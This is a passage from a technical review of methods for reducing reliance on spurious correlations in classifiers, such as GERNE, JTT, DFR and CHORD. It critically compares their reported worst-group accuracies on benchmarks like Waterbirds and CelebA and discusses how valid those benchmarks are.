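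### Validation data that resemble deployment

POTER, a more recent method, replaces the easy-feature assumption with one about the validation data. It uses a reference set, normally with group labels, to weight training examples. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* also describes a variant without group labels, which uses the whole validation set as the reference and selects models by average validation accuracy. According to the paper, this can work when the validation data are representative of the test data.

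Waterbirds meets this condition, but a random split of biased data would not, and average accuracy would then favour models that rely on the shortcut. Someone who can't collect balanced data may do better by labelling a few images. With a group-labelled reference set of only about 60 images, POTER reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.8% on Waterbirds, compared with 90.9% with the full set.

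## Benchmark results and how far to trust them

Many published comparisons of debiasing methods assume group labels for the validation data but not for the training data. GERNE leads in most of the comparisons of this kind in its own paper, but the size of its lead, and sometimes whether it leads at all, depends on where the results for competing methods come from.

### GERNE with unlabelled training groups

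The table compares GERNE with ERM, JTT and the best of the other baselines in Asaad and colleagues' GERNE paper. Scores are group-balanced accuracy for the ten-class Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, minority accuracy for bFFHQ, and worst-group accuracy for the last three datasets, where validation group labels were available. That paper reports no JTT results for the last three, so the JTT figures there come from Li and colleagues' CHORD paper.

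| Dataset and minority share | ERM | JTT | Best other baseline | GERNE | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 0.5% | 35.19 | 53.03 | LC, 71.25 ± 3.17 | 77.25 ± 0.17 | +6.00 |
| Colored MNIST, 1% | 52.09 | 62.90 | LC, 82.25 ± 2.11 | 83.98 ± 0.26 | +1.73 |
| Colored MNIST, 2% | 65.86 | 74.23 | LC, 86.21 ± 1.02 | 87.41 ± 0.31 | +1.20 |
| Colored MNIST, 5% | 82.17 | 84.03 | LC, 91.16 ± 0.97 | 90.98 ± 0.13 | −0.18 |
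| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 23.08 | 24.73 | DeNetDM, 38.93 ± 1.16 | 39.90 ± 0.48 | +0.97 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% | 28.52 | 26.90 | DeNetDM, 44.20 ± 0.77 | 45.60 ± 0.23 | +1.40 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 2% | 30.06 | 33.40 | LC, 47.81 ± 2.00 | 50.19 ± 0.18 | +2.38 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% | 39.42 | 42.20 | DeNetDM, 56.30 ± 0.42 | 56.53 ± 0.32 | +0.23 |
| bFFHQ, 0.5% | 56.70 | 65.30 | DeNetDM, 75.70 ± 2.80 | 76.80 ± 1.21 | +1.10 |
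| Waterbirds | 69.10 | 86.70 | DFR, 89.00 ± 0.20 | 90.21 ± 0.42 | +1.21 |
| CelebA | 57.60 | 81.10 | CnC, 88.80 ± 0.90 | 86.28 ± 0.12 | −2.52 |
| CivilComments | 63.20 | 69.30 | Class reweighting, 69.90 ± 0.60 | 71.00 ± 0.33 | +1.10 |

LC (logit correction) adjusts the network's outputs for the estimated bias, and DeNetDM combines networks of different depths. CnC (Correct-n-Contrast) trains a network to give similar features to images of the same class that a first model classified differently.

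GERNE beats ERM by 8 to 42 points in every row. Its lead over the best other baseline is larger than either method's standard deviation in six of the twelve rows: Colored MNIST at 0.5% and 2%, Corrupted CIFAR-10 at 1% and 2%, Waterbirds and CivilComments. Five rows are ties by the same measure. This is a lenient test because each figure comes from only three runs, and the six-point lead on Colored MNIST is the only large one. On CelebA, GERNE scores 2.5 points below CnC and is level with DFR (86.30%), which also trains on the labelled validation images.

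GERNE's gain over ERM grows as the minority shrinks, but only on Colored MNIST. The gain there is 42 points with 0.5% minority examples and 9 points with 5%, mostly because ERM itself reaches 82% once it is trained on enough digits in unusual colours. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 the gain stays between 17 and 20 points, and ERM is still below 40% when the minority share is 5%. JTT hardly improves on ERM on this dataset when minority examples are rarest, and at 1% it is 1.6 points worse.

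On three of these four benchmarks, GERNE does worse when it has to guess which examples belong to the minority group than when the groups are known. The difference is zero on Waterbirds and only 0.5 to 1.2 points on Colored MNIST, but it is 5 to 6 points on Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 8 on bFFHQ, where the guesses are probably less accurate.

### Figures copied from other papers

Asaad and colleagues ran only GERNE and its resampling setting themselves. All the other figures in their main comparisons come from earlier publications, which is normal practice but makes small leads hard to interpret.

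DFR's scores, for example, differ between papers. The figures in GERNE's paper come from the benchmark of Yang and colleagues, where DFR with validation labels reached 89.0% on Waterbirds, 86.3% on CelebA and 63.9% on CivilComments. Li and colleagues list DFR at 92.9%, 88.3% and 70.1%, using the better of the published result and their own reproduction for each competitor. Against these higher figures, GERNE is 2.7 points behind on Waterbirds and 2.0 behind on CelebA, and its lead on CivilComments shrinks from 7.1 points to 0.9.

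GERNE's comparison also omits some competitors. AFR, which needs validation group labels only for model selection, reached 90.4% on Waterbirds. DaC, a 2024 method that recombines parts of images, reached 92.3% in Luo and colleagues' table. GERNE is therefore not the best method on Waterbirds among those with this much label information, although AFR and DaC are both about four points behind it on CelebA.

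Two details of the set-up could also affect the comparison on Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10 and bFFHQ. Asaad and colleagues say that they follow earlier evaluation protocols, but they don't spell out which score they used to choose $\beta$ and $t$, so the tuning may have used group labels even though the training didn't. For Corrupted CIFAR-10 and bFFHQ, they also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. They matched the baselines' architectures, but don't say whether the baselines had the same pretraining. Qiu and colleagues found that pretraining alone can change how far a network relies on a shortcut.

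An independent re-run would settle much of this, but no other group appears to have published one. The tumour study, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Patch-wise Tumor Classification on High-Resolution Multimodal Images*, is by GERNE's authors and uses known groups. The D2CP paper includes GERNE in its results table, but the values and standard deviations are identical to the original ones.

### A row from the wrong setting

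That table, in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, also shows how easily copied figures mislead. It sorts methods by a single question, whether they use group labels, and puts JTT, GERNE and D2CP itself under "No". But JTT's figures come from models that Liu and colleagues selected with validation group labels, and the caption says that D2CP's checkpoints are the ones with the highest validation worst-group accuracy. For GERNE, the table gives the scores it reached without validation labels:

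| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| JTT, as listed | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| GERNE, as listed | 89.88 | 74.24 |
| GERNE, selected with validation group labels | 90.21 | 86.28 |
| D2CP | 90.81 | 91.80 |

GERNE is five points better than JTT on CelebA when both methods have the same information, though a reader would conclude that it is seven points worse. D2CP's lead over GERNE falls from 17.6 points to 5.5 on CelebA, and from the 0.93 points given in the paper to 0.60 on Waterbirds.

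Even the corrected comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method, because D2CP uses a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and GERNE uses a ResNet-50. Li and colleagues trained ERM and CHORD with both kinds of network. Moving from the ResNet to the transformer raised ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 72.6% to 79.0% but lowered it on CelebA from 47.2% to 39.7%. CHORD's fell by 3.7 points on Waterbirds and 1.7 on CelebA. A difference of less than one point between methods on different networks therefore doesn't show which method is better.

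### Comparing like with like

The next table includes only results from ResNet-50 networks and separates the two levels of information. None of the methods trains on group labels.

| Group labels for selection | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data | JTT (2021) | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| Validation data | CnC (2022) | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| Validation data | AFR (2023) | 90.4 | 82.0 |
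| Validation data | DaC (2024) | 92.3 | 81.9 |
| Validation data | GERNE (2025) | 90.2 | 86.3 |
| None | MaskTune (2022) | 86.4 | 78.0 |
| None | GERNE (2025) | 89.9 | 74.2 |
| None | NSF (2025) | 91.1 | 84.3 |
| None | SAGE (2026) | 89.5 | 85.7 |
| None | CHORD (2026) | 93.1 | 89.1 |

With validation labels, GERNE and CnC have the best balance across the two datasets. Without validation labels, GERNE scores 10 to 15 points below the other methods from 2025 and 2026 on CelebA. It scores below even MaskTune, which hides the image regions a first model relies on most and then trains further on what is left.

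CHORD and SAGE also rely on additional pretrained models, which GERNE does not need, so they may not keep their lead for a user without suitable ones.

Papers disagree about which methods belong in which half of such a table. Li and colleagues mark CnC as using no validation labels, but Asaad and colleagues mark it as using them, as do Luo and colleagues. Li and colleagues list uLA among the methods with group supervision, while the D2CP paper lists it among those without. The D2CP paper's listing is correct, because uLA selects models using inferred groups.

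Reported results for the same method under nominally the same conditions can also differ widely. For LfF on CelebA without validation labels, Pezeshki and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 53.0%, while Luo and colleagues report 24.4%. For JTT, they report 48.3% and 40.6% respectively. ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 57.6% in GERNE's comparison, 47.2% in CHORD's and 44.6% in SAGE's, so a method's gain over ERM can change by 13 points depending on which ERM result is used as the baseline.

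CivilComments is the hardest dataset to compare across papers. Li and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of about 80% for CHORD, NSF and two other recent methods, but 69.9% for Group DRO with true group labels. GERNE with true group labels reached 74.65%. The four recent methods have to guess the groups, so at least part of their ten-point lead over Group DRO seems more likely to come from a difference in data or set-up than from the methods themselves.

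Tables can also leave out failures. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) omits results for methods that were consistently poor or unstable even after extensive tuning with their original code. This is understandable, but it means a method's published average covers only the datasets where it worked.

### Benchmarks that disagree

One remedy is to run many methods under a single protocol. Yang and colleagues did this in 2023 with SubpopBench, the source of most of GERNE's baselines on the three larger datasets. SubpopBench predates GERNE and the other recent methods, so its rankings are now mainly of historical interest, but its results can still be used to test the benchmarks themselves.

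Bell and colleagues compared SubpopBench's published results for 22 methods and found that a method that does well on one dataset often does not do well on another. Worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated across methods, and those on Waterbirds and NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in varied contexts, were negatively correlated. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++. Scores varied about equally on Waterbirds and NICO++, with standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points, so they had not just bunched together near the top of the scale.

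Bell and colleagues then propose three criteria for a valid benchmark of spurious correlations:

- **ERM failure:** an ERM model's accuracy should differ between groups.
- **Discriminative power:** different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and differently from dissimilar ones.

They measure the first two by standard deviations. The third requires a definition of similarity, for which they introduce a statistic $K$. It compares how well two models predict the labels $Y$ of the worst test group from its inputs $X$:

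$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{RW})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{ERM})}.$$

$M_{ERM}$ is an ordinary model, and $M_{RW}$ is the same model trained with group reweighting. For a single image, $K$ would be $\log 4 = 1.39$ if the reweighted model gave the correct label a probability of 0.8 and the ERM model gave it 0.2. A high $K$ means that the worst group is difficult because of the shortcut. If $K$ is near zero, the group is about as hard for the reweighted model, which has been discouraged from using the shortcut, as it is for the ERM model. Convergent validity is the rate at which two benchmarks' agreement falls as the difference between their $K$ values grows.

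| Benchmark | $K$ | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 | DFR |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 | CBLoss |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 | LISA |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 | Group DRO |
| Colored MNIST, two classes | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 | LISA |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 | Resampling |
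| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 | CRT |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 | Group DRO |

CBLoss reweights the classes, and CRT retrains the classifier layer on balanced data. Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG, which varies the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs, fails all three criteria and that MultiNLI fails the third.

The criteria are useful but imprecise. Bell and colleagues also built a dataset of animals and plants from Asia and Europe in which geography offers no practical shortcut, and they report that it still satisfies the first two criteria. Its discriminative power is 2.96, practically the same as MetaShift's. Waterbirds owes part of its high convergent validity to Citybirds, a copy that Bell and colleagues made with urban and rural backgrounds. The two datasets have the same $K$ and naturally agree.

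For GERNE, the $K$ column is more important. The three larger datasets in its paper all have a $K$ of at least 1, so a shortcut is the main source of their difficulty. Asaad and colleagues did not test GERNE on MetaShift, MultiNLI or NICO++, where $K$ is close to zero or negative. The disagreement between Waterbirds and NICO++ is a reason not to assume that GERNE's results would carry over.

Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to compute $K$ for their own data and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest $K$. They tested this advice by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new problem. Following it gave the best result, or tied for it, on five datasets, but the gains were small and one of the losses was large. On average, worst-group accuracy was 0.3 points higher than always using Group DRO and 0.5 points lower than always using resampling. Computing $K$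 also requires group labels, so practitioners without them can't follow the advice.

Their experiments also suggest that GERNE's paper reports too low a figure for resampling on Waterbirds. Following SubpopBench's methodology, they measured 85.6% for resampling, which would put GERNE 4.6 points ahead when groups are known.

### Small datasets with biased validation data

Benchmarks such as Waterbirds are also easier than many real problems because their validation sets contain plenty of minority examples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender, April 2026) removes this advantage. Its training and validation data are both scarce, and the spurious correlation is extremely strong in both. The study uses synthetic and real images and makes two biased versions of each dataset, one with the spurious feature distributed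 symmetrically over the classes and one with it distributed asymmetrically.

Delzer and Bender re-implemented five correction methods. Group DRO and DFR serve as the conventional baselines, though they apply Group DRO to an already trained biased model instead of training with it from the start. The other three use explanations of a network's decisions:

- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the spurious attribute and projects it out.
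- RR-ClArC penalizes the network during training for being sensitive to that direction.
- CFKD (counterfactual knowledge distillation) generates altered versions of images that would change the network's prediction and adds them to the training data.

All except CFKD need group labels, so Delzer and Bender ran these methods once with true labels and once with labels inferred by SpRAy.

The explanation-based methods generally did better than Group DRO and DFR, and CFKD improved generalization most consistently. SpRAy worked less well with complex features and very small minorities. The finding most relevant to GERNE is that model selection becomes unreliable when minority examples are scarce. But the study does not test GERNE or JTT, so it is unknown how well two-stage schemes would work under these conditions. Others also need to confirm the study's favourable result for CFKD, because Bender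 is the first author of the 2023 paper that proposed the method.

### When the methods helped, and when they did harm

The table collects results from different experiments and includes the ERM figure from the same comparison where one exists. Scores for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments are worst-group accuracies.

| Condition | Method and dataset | Score | ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Helped** | | | |
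| Easy shortcut, very few minority images | GERNE, Colored MNIST with 0.5% minority | 77.3 | 35.2 |
| Group labels in the validation data | GERNE, CelebA | 86.3 | 57.6 |
| No group labels, but balanced validation data | GERNE, Waterbirds | 89.9 | 69.1 |
| No minority images in training | LfF, Waterbirds with a 100% correlation | 61.5 | 46.4 |
| **Little or no difference** | | | |
| No group labels, biased validation data | GERNE, CivilComments | 63.1 | 63.2 |
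| Groups based on the wrong attribute | Group DRO and resampling, average of four datasets | 69.4 | 70.5 |
| **Did worse than ERM** | | | |
| No group labels, biased validation data | LfF, CelebA | 24.4 | 44.6 |
| 10% of the class labels wrong | JTT, Waterbirds | 56.5 | 64.8 |
| Shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature | Four methods, Hard Staircase | 35 to 64 | 78 |
| Core feature easier to learn than the spurious one | EIIL, coloured digits with colour as the core feature | 17.8 | 80.1 |

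*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* reports 61.5% for LfF on Waterbirds without minority images, which is surprising because the method has no minority to find. LfF may have given more weight to images with unclear or untypical backgrounds, which would also make the network use the bird. The result is still far below the 79.1% that the paper reports for LfF with 5% minority images. The two figures for LfF on CelebA come from different experiments, but the 20-point gap between them is too large for ordinary variation between runs to explain.

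Two of these conditions are fairly easy to check. Relabelling a few hundred examples gives a reasonable estimate of how many class labels are wrong, and labelling the suspected attribute in a small part of the validation set shows whether the groups there are balanced.
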